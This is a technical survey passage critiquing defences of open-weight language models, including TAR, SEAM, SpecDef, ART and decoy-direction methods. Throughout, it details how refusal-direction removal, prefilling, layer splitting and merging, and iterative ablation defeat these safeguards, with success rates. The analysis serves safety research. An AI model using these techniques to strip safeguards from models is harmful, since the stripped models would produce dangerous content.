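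*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested removing a refusal direction from versions of TAR and SEAM that protect refusal. The direction was estimated at each layer as a difference in means over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues had removed one direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, whereas Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at three strengths. The weakest edit stops the layer from writing along the direction, and the strongest reverses what the layer writes along it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this gives 96 edited models.

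They used three sets of harmful requests (BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench) and a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not. The table gives success rates before and after removing the direction.

| Llama-3.1-8B | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

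TAR has two figures in two of the rows because the paper's tables disagree. The main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while an appendix gives 68% and 77% for what should be the same search. The October 2026 revision still contains both sets. The HarmBench figures can't both be right for one model and one judge, because in the appendix five edits picked at random succeed on 52% of requests, which is more than the 33% in the main results.

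In every table, SEAM lowered compliance before the attack but made little difference after it. TAR seems to resist the attack on BeaverTails, but on HarmBench the TAR model complied with 29% of requests before the attack, about four times the rate of the model without TAR.

Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. This had little effect on the 8B models but a larger effect on some smaller ones. In a 3B Llama model with SEAM, direction removal alone succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests, and adding prefilling raised that to 80%.

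### Ninety-six tries at each request

The success rates in the table are the share of requests that at least one of the 96 edited models answered harmfully. The rate before the attack comes from a single unedited model, so some of the increase could come from having more tries rather than from removing the direction.

Kuo and colleagues provide figures that help separate the two effects. They calculated how often the attack would succeed with smaller random samples of the 96 edits, and they also chose one edit on validation data and used it for every request. These are the results on BeaverTails:

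| Llama-3.1-8B | No attack | 1 random edit | 20 random edits | All 96 edits | 1 chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 4% | 39% | 73% | 58% |
| TAR | 5% | 5% | 19% | 26% | 6% |

For SEAM, a typical edit has almost no effect, but a well-chosen one makes the model comply with more than half of the requests. We should expect this if refusal depends on a direction that only some layers write strongly. An attacker could make that edit, save the model and share it.

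For TAR, the chosen edit is hardly better than no attack. The success rate rises to 26% only when different edits can succeed on different requests. Six independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success, would break about 26% of requests. The edited models are far from independent, but 96 of them could plausibly reach that rate by chance. A proper control would make 96 tries on the defended model, each with a random direction removed. Without that control, the BeaverTails result is poor evidence that TAR depends on a single refusal direction. The AdvBench result is somewhat better evidence, since a single edit chosen at random succeeded 13% of the time on average, compared with 4% for the unedited model.

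Counting the best of many tries is fair in itself, since someone with the weights can run all 96 models and keep whichever answer is useful. But this attack is harder than it looks, because the attacker has to recognise the useful answer and may not be able to when the subject is unfamiliar and dangerous. Qi and colleagues' best-of-five runs don't have this problem, because their attacker selects one fine-tuned model and uses it for every question.

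### Whether these were fair copies of the defences

Kuo and colleagues trained TAR and SEAM themselves, so a weak result could reflect flaws in their copies rather than in the methods. Their TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the model without added defences and 63.0% for SEAM. Since guessing scores 25%, the TAR model had lost almost half of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. It may therefore fail to write a convincing harmful answer because it is less capable, and the classifier would count that failure as safety. Removing the direction barely changed the TAR model's MMLU score, which was then 48.4%, but lowered the quality of its answers to ordinary instructions.

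The choice of judge also affects how strong TAR appears. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used another classifier, which counted direction removal as successful on 83% of requests for TAR, 98% for SEAM and 99% for the undefended model. The gap between 26% and 83% may arise because the second classifier accepts vague or garbled answers that the first rejects. TAR's resistance also varied with the base model. On a 1B Gemma model, even with the original judge, direction removal succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests against TAR, close to the 80% against SEAM.

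The copy of SEAM is doubtful for a different reason. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture of 10% harmful and 90% harmless data, and its success rate on harmful requests rose to 73.4%, almost as high as the undefended model's 76.6%. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on Llama-2-7B, a mixture with 20% harmful data raised SEAM's harmfulness score to only 9.5%, while the undefended model reached 76.6%. The two tests used different base models, harmless data and lengths of training. Either the copy was weaker than the original, or SEAM's protection against fine-tuning doesn't carry over well to other setups.

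The conclusion about SEAM doesn't depend on this copy. By March 2026, an appendix to the SEAM paper already contained a test of direction removal, although Kuo and colleagues write that nobody had evaluated these safeguards against it. Wang and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' weight edit with its original settings. It succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended Llama-2-7B and 98% of the time on their own SEAM model. Extra training on more varied refusals lowered the SEAM model's rate to 36%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate 2026 study, likewise found that a 1B Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard remained brittle under refusal ablation or prefilled replies.

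No comparable test supports the result for TAR. Kuo and colleagues also tested only its refusal version, which Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found to help only marginally. Removing a refusal direction provides little evidence about how well TAR suppresses hazardous knowledge, which is its main use. There, an attacker would more likely look for the noise that TAR's initial unlearning step adds.

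### Whether anyone predicted the break from inside

The attack on SEAM and TAR came from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who removed the refusal direction from models with ordinary safety training. Kuo and colleagues tried the same removal on defended models, reasoning that the defences guard against learning harmful behaviour but the models already have the knowledge behind it. Reading the defences' training losses could have led to the same prediction, since neither loss contains a term that would make refusal depend on anything new. The prediction needed no measurement of the defended models, and it didn't explain why TAR would hold up better than SEAM.

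Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) complain in *One Step to the Side* that researchers mostly test defences of this kind against fixed attacks that take no account of the defence. In the SEAM paper, Wang and colleagues did try to adapt their attacks to the defence. They added ordinary data to protect the model's general abilities, put noise into the gradients, and froze the middle layers. Their most targeted attack used a loss term that directly opposed the coupling of the gradients. All of these attacks failed. The most targeted one tried to undo SEAM's mechanism by training, whereas the attack that succeeded, a standard edit from another paper, did not involve that mechanism.

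Kuo and colleagues analysed the defended models' activations only after attacking the models. They removed a direction from each model, let it write 128 tokens in reply to harmful and harmless prompts, and plotted its activations in two dimensions. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the TAR model, closer in the SEAM model and closest in the undefended one. The models' resistance to the attack followed the same order, and Kuo and colleagues suggest that a good safeguard depends on telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

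The timing of the measurement weakens this explanation. After 128 tokens, a model is partway through either a refusal or an ordinary answer. Its activations would differ between the two for that reason alone, so the separation could be a result of refusing rather than its cause. Harmful and harmless prompts were clearly distinguishable before the undefended model had written anything, yet removing a direction still made it comply. An analyst who saw TAR's clearer separation in advance might even have predicted the opposite result, because a difference in means is easiest to estimate when the two groups are far apart.

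## SpecDef: slowing fine-tuning by enlarging singular values

TAR and SEAM both train a model to resist fine-tuning, and their developers could find out what that training had achieved only by attacking the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead used the mathematics of optimisation to identify a property of the weights that limits how fast a model can train. Their edit, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), changes this property without changing the model's answers. They also prove that an attacker can undo the edit, and then carry out the attack they had predicted from the proof.

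Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues were more hopeful in an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They presented the method as a lock on all further training and compared it to digital rights management, the technology publishers use to prevent copying.

### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

Fine-tuning lowers a loss by moving the weights a short way downhill, over and over. The gradient gives the slope, and the learning rate η sets the length of each step:

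new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, limits how large η can be. For example, the loss (L/2)w², with a single weight w, has slope Lw and curvature L, so one step turns w into (1 − ηL)w. With η = 1/L, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in a single step. With η between 1/L and 2/L, it overshoots but still gets closer each time. With η above 2/L, each step moves the weight further from zero, and training diverges.

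A real model has billions of weights, and its sharpest direction limits the step size in all the others. Suppose a second weight has curvature 1 and matters most to the attacker. If L, the curvature in the sharpest direction, is 2, a rate of 1/L halves the second weight's remaining distance at every step. If L is 10,000, the rate falls to 0.0001, and halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

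Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker. A defender could trap the weights in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. A defender could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to a good solution for most tasks. Curvature is more promising because a defender can raise it without limit. In the standard formulas, the number of steps grows with L² for plain gradient descent and with √L for the best possible method that uses only gradients. These formulas give the number of steps that suffices in the worst case, so they don't prove that any particular attack must be slow.

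### How a large singular value creates curvature

The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of weights. Its largest singular value measures the sharpest curvature. Computing this value for a large model is impractical, so Rosati and colleagues looked for a bound on it that depends on individual weight matrices.

A network of three weights in a row shows the idea. Its output is w₃w₂w₁x, and the second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x. The curvature between the two outer weights is therefore proportional to the middle one. In a full network, parts of the Hessian have the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix and A and C depend on the data and the other layers. The paper proves that

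σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, and σ(A) and σ(C) are whichever singular values of A and C make the bound tightest. The cosines measure the alignment between the directions in which the three matrices stretch. If the directions compared by a cosine are at right angles, that cosine is zero and the bound is trivial.

The researchers checked the bound on networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian. When they set one matrix's largest singular value to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580. These figures are for the curvature of the network's output. The paper's argument applies to the curvature of the loss only while the model still fits the training data badly, which is usually true at the start of an attack but less so near the end.

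### Enlarging a matrix and cancelling the effect

Setting a singular value to 10,000 would normally break a model. SpecDef avoids this by inserting an extra layer after each matrix it edits. The edit multiplies the matrix's largest singular values by a factor α, and the extra layer scales the same directions down by α. Suppose a matrix stretches two directions by 3 and 1, and α is 1,000. The edited matrix stretches the first direction by 3,000, and the extra layer shrinks it by a factor of 1,000, so the two directions are still stretched by 3 and 1 overall.

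The edit needs no harmful data and no training. In most language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Editing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. Even with α at one billion, scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point.

The three-weight network also shows why fine-tuning goes wrong after a weight is enlarged. If we replace w₂ with 1,000w₂ and add a compensating weight c = 0.001, the output, w₃c(1,000w₂)w₁x, is the same as before. But a training step that moves c from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the output, while the same change to a weight near 1 would barely affect it. The factor of 1,000 remains in the second derivative with respect to c and w₁, but c cancels it in the second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃.

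The sharp curvature is therefore confined to directions that change the edited pair. The paper's formal proof that SpecDef raises curvature uses the layers on either side of the pair, where the enlargement cancels, so the proof doesn't establish the increase. The experiments on small networks measured curvature between the compensating layer and an earlier one, where curvature does increase.

Unlike TAR and SEAM, SpecDef blocks training on any data, harmful or not. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation. It weakens their suggestion that SpecDef could stop honest users from removing safeguards by accident, because it would also block the fine-tuning those users want to do.

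### Earlier defences at several learning rates

Before testing SpecDef, the researchers ran the same attack on models that other groups had released. They fine-tuned each one on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. An attack ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model collapsed, or after 510 steps. They defined collapse as a doubling of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They ran each attack three times at each of five learning rates, chosen to cover the range in which an undefended model learns without diverging.

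The table gives average final accuracy and the number of steps for three of the five rates.

| Llama 8B model | Before the attack | Lowest rate | 5 times that rate | 30 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 60.7%, 93 steps | 65.1%, 30 steps | 60.9%, 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8%, 510 steps | 62.5%, 40 steps | 65.1%, 23 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 59.5%, 300 steps | 60.9%, 33 steps | 64.3%, 23 steps |
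| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8%, 510 steps | 62.9%, 40 steps | 65.0%, 33 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6%, 510 steps | 61.3%, 66 steps | 63.1%, 46 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7%, 510 steps | 60.9%, 126 steps | 61.8%, 66 steps |

At the lowest rate, TAR looks like a success, since 510 steps of training gained the attacker less than two points. At five times that rate, the attack passed 60% in about 126 steps. TAR still made the attack slower, by a factor of four at this rate and almost seven at the highest, but an attacker can easily afford 126 steps. (A model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data held out longer than TAR at the higher rates.)

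The sweep is more useful for comparing how long each defence delays training, with the undefended model as the control, than for measuring how much suppressed knowledge came back. The 60% target is well above the undefended model's score of 48.2%, so the training must also have taught the models something, perhaps just the style of the questions. The usual formula gives a recovered share of 166% for the attack on TAR at the second rate.

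Training for longer also weakens defences. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six other defences on four models at three learning rates, continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Any increase counted, however small, and one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. But on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

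### SpecDef under the same attack

With α at 10,000, SpecDef made the model collapse in every run, at all five learning rates. The model had been treated with ELM, an unlearning method that on its own delayed the attack by at most 120 steps. With SpecDef added, perplexity had doubled by the first check, at step ten, and accuracy on the biology questions ended between 17% and 20%. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a model that works.

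Other attacks required a larger multiplier. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on harmful requests and answers, some runs still trained at an α of 10,000 at four of the five rates, and α had to reach one million before every run collapsed. They also tried three optimisers that might cope better because they adjust their steps to the curvature. The best of these, Muon, still trained in some runs at 10,000, but every run collapsed at 100,000.

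The choice of learning rates favours SpecDef in one respect. The language-model tests tried no rate below the lowest at which an undefended model learns. Under SpecDef, however, small changes to the compensating layers have large effects, so an attacker may be able to learn with much smaller steps. This seems to have happened in an image test, where the researchers applied SpecDef with α at 10,000 to a version of Stable Diffusion that could no longer imitate Van Gogh. Retraining at the usual learning rate failed to restore the style, but at a hundredth or a thousandth of that rate it worked about as well as ordinary retraining did without the defence. Raising α to one billion prevented this at every rate they tried.

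A defender who uses SpecDef must therefore make the multiplier so large that any step small enough to be stable is lost to rounding.

### A small multiplier as an attack

SpecDef helps the attacker when its multiplier is too small. The clearest example came from a model protected by RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, the model gave harmful answers about 10% of the time after 2,597 steps of harmful fine-tuning. After the researchers added SpecDef with a multiplier (α) of 1,000, about 40 steps raised this to 70%, and none of the runs collapsed.

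This effect fits what Rosati and colleagues found in the earlier defences. To test whether these methods had been raising curvature, they computed the singular values of every layer in the defended models. The values were nearly the same as in the original Llama, and none exceeded about 15. The defences had not made the weights unusually small in any direction either. Gradients at the start of an attack were often larger than in the undefended model, which agrees with the very large early gradients that Qi and colleagues saw in TAR. In runs where RepNoise, NPO and a related method called GradDiff resisted the attack, the gradients later became tiny and the loss stopped changing.

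The researchers guessed from this pattern that the defences work through alignment, meaning that training arranged the network so that the changes an attacker needs lie along directions the weight matrices stretch very little. The loss would then be almost flat in those directions, while the singular values stayed normal. If so, sharpening the curvature a little should make the attack work again.

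They tested this by applying SpecDef, with α set to 10, to 20 layers of each defended model. The RMU model, which had failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, reached it in about 23. RepNoise took 26 steps, NPO 73, and GradDiff 196. TAR's results were mixed, with an average accuracy of 51% and at least one run that collapsed.

The measurements came before the attack, which mostly worked, but its success is weak evidence for the explanation. The same edit also cut the undefended model's time from 100 steps to 20, so it speeds up training in general. A higher learning rate also achieves most of what the edit does. In the sweep, a fivefold increase brought RMU and RepNoise down to about 40 steps each and NPO to 66. Flat directions would protect a model if sharp directions elsewhere prevented the attacker from raising the learning rate, but the sweep had already raised it thirtyfold without a collapse.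 Nobody measured the alignment itself. The researchers also tested whether the defences work by making gradients noisy. Averaging over more examples hardly weakened most of the methods, which suggests that noise isn't the main cause but doesn't fully rule it out.

### Splitting a matrix into factors

The main attack on SpecDef reverses its construction. An attacker who finds a matrix with a very large singular value M can replace it with several matrices whose product is the same. With two factors, if one has a largest singular value of r, the other needs at least M/r. The attacker minimizes the larger of these two values by making both equal to √M. With k factors, the attacker can at best reduce the largest singular value of every factor to M^(1/k).

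Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value of an n-layer network from M to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1) × n additional layers. The model grows in proportion to k, but the defender has to increase the multiplier exponentially in k to offset the added layers.

They tested this by enlarging the singular values of a single layer in the ELM-unlearned Llama and then splitting that layer into factors. The table shows the multiplier that remains in each factor, ignoring the layer's modest original singular values, and whether fine-tuning then reached 60% accuracy on the biology questions.

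| Number of factors | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000: fails | 1,000,000: fails | 1,000,000,000: fails |
| 2 | 316: works, 130 steps | 1,000: fails | 31,623: fails |
| 3 | 46: works, 80 steps | 100: works, 100 steps | 1,000: fails |
| 4 | 18: works, 30 steps | 32: works, 30 steps | 178: works, 30 steps |

Training works whenever the remaining multiplier is 316 or less and fails whenever it is 1,000 or more. Splitting 10⁶ into two factors and 10⁹ into three both leave 1,000, and both fail, even though the starting multipliers differ by a factor of a thousand. Once the first two columns have located the threshold, the theorem gives the number of factors needed in the third, a more exact prediction than any of the attacks on TAR or SEAM produced. At this threshold, an attacker facing a multiplier of 10²⁰ would need eight factors. The threshold applies to one layer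 at one learning rate, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

Splitting requires more parameters when SpecDef is applied across the whole network. The researchers applied it to nearly every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. The compensating layers alone increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. They report that undoing the defence then required a model about four times larger again when α was 100,000, six times when it was one million and ten times when it was ten million. Splitting needed more factors than in the single-layer test because moderate singular values in many layers multiply together.

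The largest of these multiples doesn't match the paper's other figures. At ten million, the split model had 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times as many as the defended model. Memory use rose by the same factor, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. The tenfold figure may refer to the number of factors for each matrix. Either way, time per step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so a hundred steps would take about 13 minutes.

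### Merging the layers back together

Another attack takes much less compute. There is no nonlinear operation between an edited matrix and its compensating layer, so an attacker can multiply the two together to recover the original matrix, apart from rounding errors. In the earlier example, 3,000 × 0.001 gives back 3. This takes one matrix multiplication per edited layer and removes the extra layers, so SmolLM2 would shrink from 876 million parameters to 360 million, whereas splitting expanded it to 4.99 billion.

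Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark on implementation, writing that SpecDef "is not secure" because an adversary may combine the compensated layers. They didn't try to hide the layers because they expected the splitting attack to defeat any method of this kind. But they later write that "cheaper attacks are unlikely", and give two examples that fail. Scaling a matrix down leaves its smallest singular values too small for stable training, and rounding or clipping the weights destroys the model. Both examples alter each matrix separately, but an adversary can merge the paired layers, so the claim is false for SpecDef as published.

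*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers, as SpecDef does. An attacker can multiply the matrices together, decompose the product and split it evenly, and the result does not depend on the matrix the defender chose. A defender can also hide a scaling factor on either side of a ReLU, a simple activation function that lets positive factors pass through, but the attacker can compare the sizes of neighbouring layers and rebalance them. The paper describes the extra effort of reversing known symmetries like these as "negligible".

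The three-weight network suggests another easy attack. Because only the edited pairs have sharp curvature, an attacker who froze them and trained the other layers would be minimizing the same loss function as in the undefended model. In most of the language-model experiments, SpecDef edited only five matrices. Rosati and colleagues don't report testing this attack or merging each pair, but both attacks follow from the fact that each pair computes exactly what the original matrix did.

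None of these attacks requires the original model or any prompts. The safeguard is visible in the weights because some singular values are thousands of times larger than normal and adjacent layers shrink the same directions. It is the easiest to find by inspection of the safeguards examined so far, and it takes the least work to remove.

### What the theorem covers

The splitting theorem gives a number of layers sufficient to bring the singular values down. It therefore limits the resources a defence of this kind can make an attack require, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs that many layers. The SmolLM2 figures measure the resources used by one particular attack, although the paper describes the experiments as measuring the minimum budget.

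A second theorem is meant to extend the SpecDef result to a whole class of defences. It assumes that the input data are bounded and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives don't amplify their inputs much, which is roughly true of common functions such as GELU. Under these assumptions, neither the data nor the activations can raise curvature beyond a fixed limit. A defence that raises it without limit must therefore do so through the weight matrices, which an attacker can split. The proof covers simple feed-forward networks, and the authors argue more informally that it extends to attention and normalisation layers.

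Rosati and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that the attack applies to any safeguard that works by making harmful training take longer, which goes further than the proofs. A defence might raise curvature by a large but limited amount in some other way. It might also slow training without enlarging any singular values, in which case splitting the matrices would not help an attacker. Rosati and colleagues' measurements suggest that RepNoise and NPO work this way. Both failed when the learning rate was raised, but that is an experimental result about particular models and is weak evidence of what a better version could do.

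The theorems also don't apply to defences that make each training step use more resources. Sakamoto and colleagues propose DLR-Lock, which replaces each MLP with a deep stack of narrow layers trained to compute nearly the same function. The computer can discard intermediate results when running the model but has to store them during training, so training memory grows with the depth of the stack. The researchers attacked the method themselves by freezing parts of the network and by training ordinary MLPs to replace the stacks, and report that none of these attacks restored efficient fine-tuning. Like SpecDef, DLR-Lock also increases the resources needed for harmless fine-tuning.

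## Defences built to withstand direction removal

TAR and SEAM guard against fine-tuning, but removing a refusal direction, which requires no fine-tuning, bypassed SEAM and partly bypassed TAR. Other developers have designed defences specifically against direction removal. Most of these defences try to keep the model refusing after an attacker has removed a direction, or to stop the attacker from finding the right direction. Fool's Gold instead lets the attacker remove refusal, and the model then gives wrong answers.

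### Longer refusals and random ablation

The simplest of these defences changes only the training data. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned three small chat models on refusals that explain at length why the model is declining. After direction removal, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, while those of the baseline models fell by 70–80%. A long refusal spreads the behaviour over many tokens, so it no longer depends on a stock phrase at the start. This probably makes refusal harder to remove, but it is not evidence that the refusal direction has gone.

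*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) presents DeepRefusal, which randomly ablates the refusal direction during fine-tuning so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training. In trials where the direction was updated as the model changed, the updated directions were unstable and often failed the basic tests of adding and removing them.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *INSEP* that this whole family of defences may only move the weakness, because a model trained with random ablation may learn to refuse through another direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still produce clearly different activations in the trained model, so an attacker can compute a new difference in means from other prompts or at another layer.

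Tests of ReFAT, a closely related defence, support the objection. ReFAT also ablates the refusal direction at random, but re-estimates it as training goes on. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) attacked a Llama-3 8B model with this defence. Ordinary direction removal, which relies on one way of estimating the direction, succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% without the defence. Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for the best direction and strength for a weight edit, succeeded on 85.3%, compared with 88.7% without the defence.

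### ART: simulating the attack

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is Kuo and colleagues' answer to the attack they used on TAR and SEAM. During training, ART computes a difference in means at every layer and finds the layer where removing it most helps the model produce harmful answers. It then adjusts the weights to lower

−log(loss on harmful answers, direction removed) + γ × (loss on harmless text, model intact)

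The first term raises the attacked copy's loss on harmful answers, and the logarithm weakens this effect as the loss grows. The second term, weighted by γ, preserves the intact model. ART uses the same gradient shortcut as TAR.

Kuo and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B models this way for 200 steps and repeated their earlier attack, again counting it as successful if any of the edited models gave a harmful answer. Each cell shows the attack's success rate without ART, then with it.

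| Gemma-3-1B | Direction removed | Direction removed and reply prefilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% | 0% → 11% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5% |

ART helped in every row, but the attack still worked on about half the requests or more. ART alone did better against direction removal than ART combined with either older defence. Part of the gain on the undefended model may be general caution, since after ART it began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. A comparison with 200 steps of ordinary safety training would help separate that caution from protection specific to ART, but Kuo and colleagues don't report one.

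On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different judge, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%. It did not lower the success rate of fine-tuning, which was 76.6% without ART and 76.8% with it. Adding ART to TAR lowered both rates, from 83% to 67% for direction removal and from 50.4% to 43% for fine-tuning.

The evaluation included no attack designed against ART. Every edit changed a single layer, which is the kind of edit ART simulates. Kuo and colleagues did not try removing one direction from all layers at once, or removing several directions. They also did not examine how ART affects activations, so it is unclear whether the refusal direction became less important or just moved.

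### Planting a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) corrupts the attacker's measurement of the refusal mechanism without changing the mechanism itself. In each of several layers (6 to 14 in Llama-3 8B), Muhamed and colleagues overwrite an MLP neuron that contributes little to the output. The new neuron measures how far an activation lies along the refusal direction. If the value is positive, the neuron adds a vector along a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, and the vector's size grows roughly as the square of the value. Activations from harmful prompts then have a large decoy component that those from harmless prompts mostly lack, so the difference between their means points mainly along the decoy direction.

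Gradient descent chooses the decoy directions while the rest of the model stays frozen. One term in the loss simulates the attack by estimating a direction on the defended model, ablating it and penalising any change in the output. On Llama-3 8B, the finished defence cut the success rate of direction removal from 85.1% to 1.8%, while random decoy directions cut it only to 72.3%. The success rate stayed below 10% on all 13 models that Muhamed and colleagues defended. One optimisation run took about two minutes on a single GPU.

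A two-dimensional example shows why the neuron squares its input. Let the first coordinate be the refusal signal and the second the decoy, and suppose harmless prompts sit at zero. If the decoy were ten times the signal, two harmful prompts with signals of 1 and 3 would give (1, 10) and (3, 30). Both points and the difference in means lie on the same line, so ablating that direction removes the refusal signal along with the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear decoy like this, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time.

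If the decoy is five times the square of the refusal signal, the same prompts give (1, 5) and (3, 45), with a mean of (2, 25). Ablating the mean's direction leaves a refusal signal of about 0.6 in the first prompt and −0.6 in the second. Squaring therefore preserves some of the signal in some prompts, but this doesn't seem enough to explain a success rate of 1.8%.

The position of the decoys probably matters as well. The attacker measures all the directions on the intact model, where decoys from earlier layers still dominate the difference in later ones. The attack then removes those decoys early, so the directions it removes in later layers mostly match decoys that are already gone and largely miss any refusal signal those layers write.

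### One strong decoy or several weaker ones

An attacker can respond by removing several directions at once. Instead of averaging, the attacker keeps many separate harmful-minus-harmless differences and ablates the k directions in which they are largest. To analyse this attack, Muhamed and colleagues define a decoy response matrix, A. It has a row for each decoy direction and a column for each difference, and each entry gives the amount of that decoy in that difference. They prove that

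overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k(A) − ρ)

The overlap is 0 if the k removed directions are all at right angles to refusal and 1 if they include a refusal direction. σ_k(A) is the k-th largest singular value of A, ρ is the size of everything in the differences other than decoys, and ρ_R is the part of ρ that lies along refusal. The bound applies only if σ_k(A) exceeds ρ, so the defender needs at least k strong decoys that vary independently.

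With a single decoy neuron per layer, the two largest singular values were 158.8 and 0.17. If ρ were 3 and ρ_R were 2, the theorem would limit an attacker removing one direction to an overlap of at most 0.013, but it would give no guarantee against an attacker removing two. Adding neurons that read the same signal doesn't help, because their outputs rise and fall together. DDO can instead make groups of neurons read slightly different directions, but then they share the available strength. For a total strength B, the k-th singular value can be at most B/√k, so a total of 100 allows one decoy of strength 100 or four of strength 50. In practice, four neurons with different inputs split the strength very unevenly, with singular values of 82.6, 5.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

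A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. In the linear example, removing a direction that has an overlap of only 0.1 with refusal erases the refusal signal completely. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that any link between overlap and harmful compliance is an assumption of their model.

They tested the attack on Llama-3 8B in two experiments. The undefended model's success rate was 80%.

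| Directions removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one decoy neuron per layer | 4% | 16% | 21% | 29% | 39% | 79% |
| Second experiment, one per layer | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | not tested |
| Second experiment, four per layer | 27% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | not tested |

In the first experiment, protection fades as the attacker removes more directions and is gone at 32. The second experiment is meant to demonstrate the trade-off. Four decoys protected the model less well than one when the attacker removed a single direction, and slightly better when the attacker removed 16. But the two experiments' results for one decoy and 16 removed directions differ by 34 points. The neurons in the second experiment respond to a slightly altered direction, which may explain the gap. Oddly, removing more directions also made the attack in the second experiment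 weaker. Removing many directions may have damaged the model, but the paper reports no measure of answer quality for these runs. These results are weak evidence for using several decoys.

### Attackers who know about the decoys

Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that the developer used DDO but has no copy of the original weights and does no fine-tuning. This attacker can ablate the first direction, measure again with the ablation running, and repeat. Against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, the attack's success rate was 0% after one round, 28% after three and 65% after five, compared with a highest rate of 73% on the undefended model. The attack also lowered the defended model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, from 7.67 to 6.17 by the fifth round. The undefended model scored 7.47 after one round. Eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on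 one GPU.

DDO therefore hides the signature of refusal without removing the weakness. Circuit breakers also appeared more robust than they were. One round of ablation succeeded on none of the requests, but three rounds succeeded on 75%. However, the judge had already marked 32% of that model's answers as harmful before any attack.

Heretic did worse against DDO, with a success rate of 18%. Its success rate was 1.3% against RepBend, a defence that retrains the model to reshape its activations on harmful text. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many parameters, which makes it harder to target than a small edit.

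The planted neurons should also be visible in the weights. Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, and DDO points both along the refusal direction, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. Ranking neurons by this similarity ought to find the planted ones, and deleting them ought to bring direction removal back to its 80% success rate. In the test, the success rate reached only 17%, which Muhamed and colleagues count as partial recovery. Either the ranking missed planted neurons, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, or the decoys can't be the only reason the model resists direction removal. An attacker who found a planted neuron could also try reading the refusal direction from its input weights, but the paper reports no test of this.

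### Aliases and overlapping activations

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the refusal signal instead of adding a decoy beside it. The edited matrix writes a weak random vector, the alias, where the original would have written along the refusal direction. Truong then edits the later matrices to respond to the alias as they did to the original signal.

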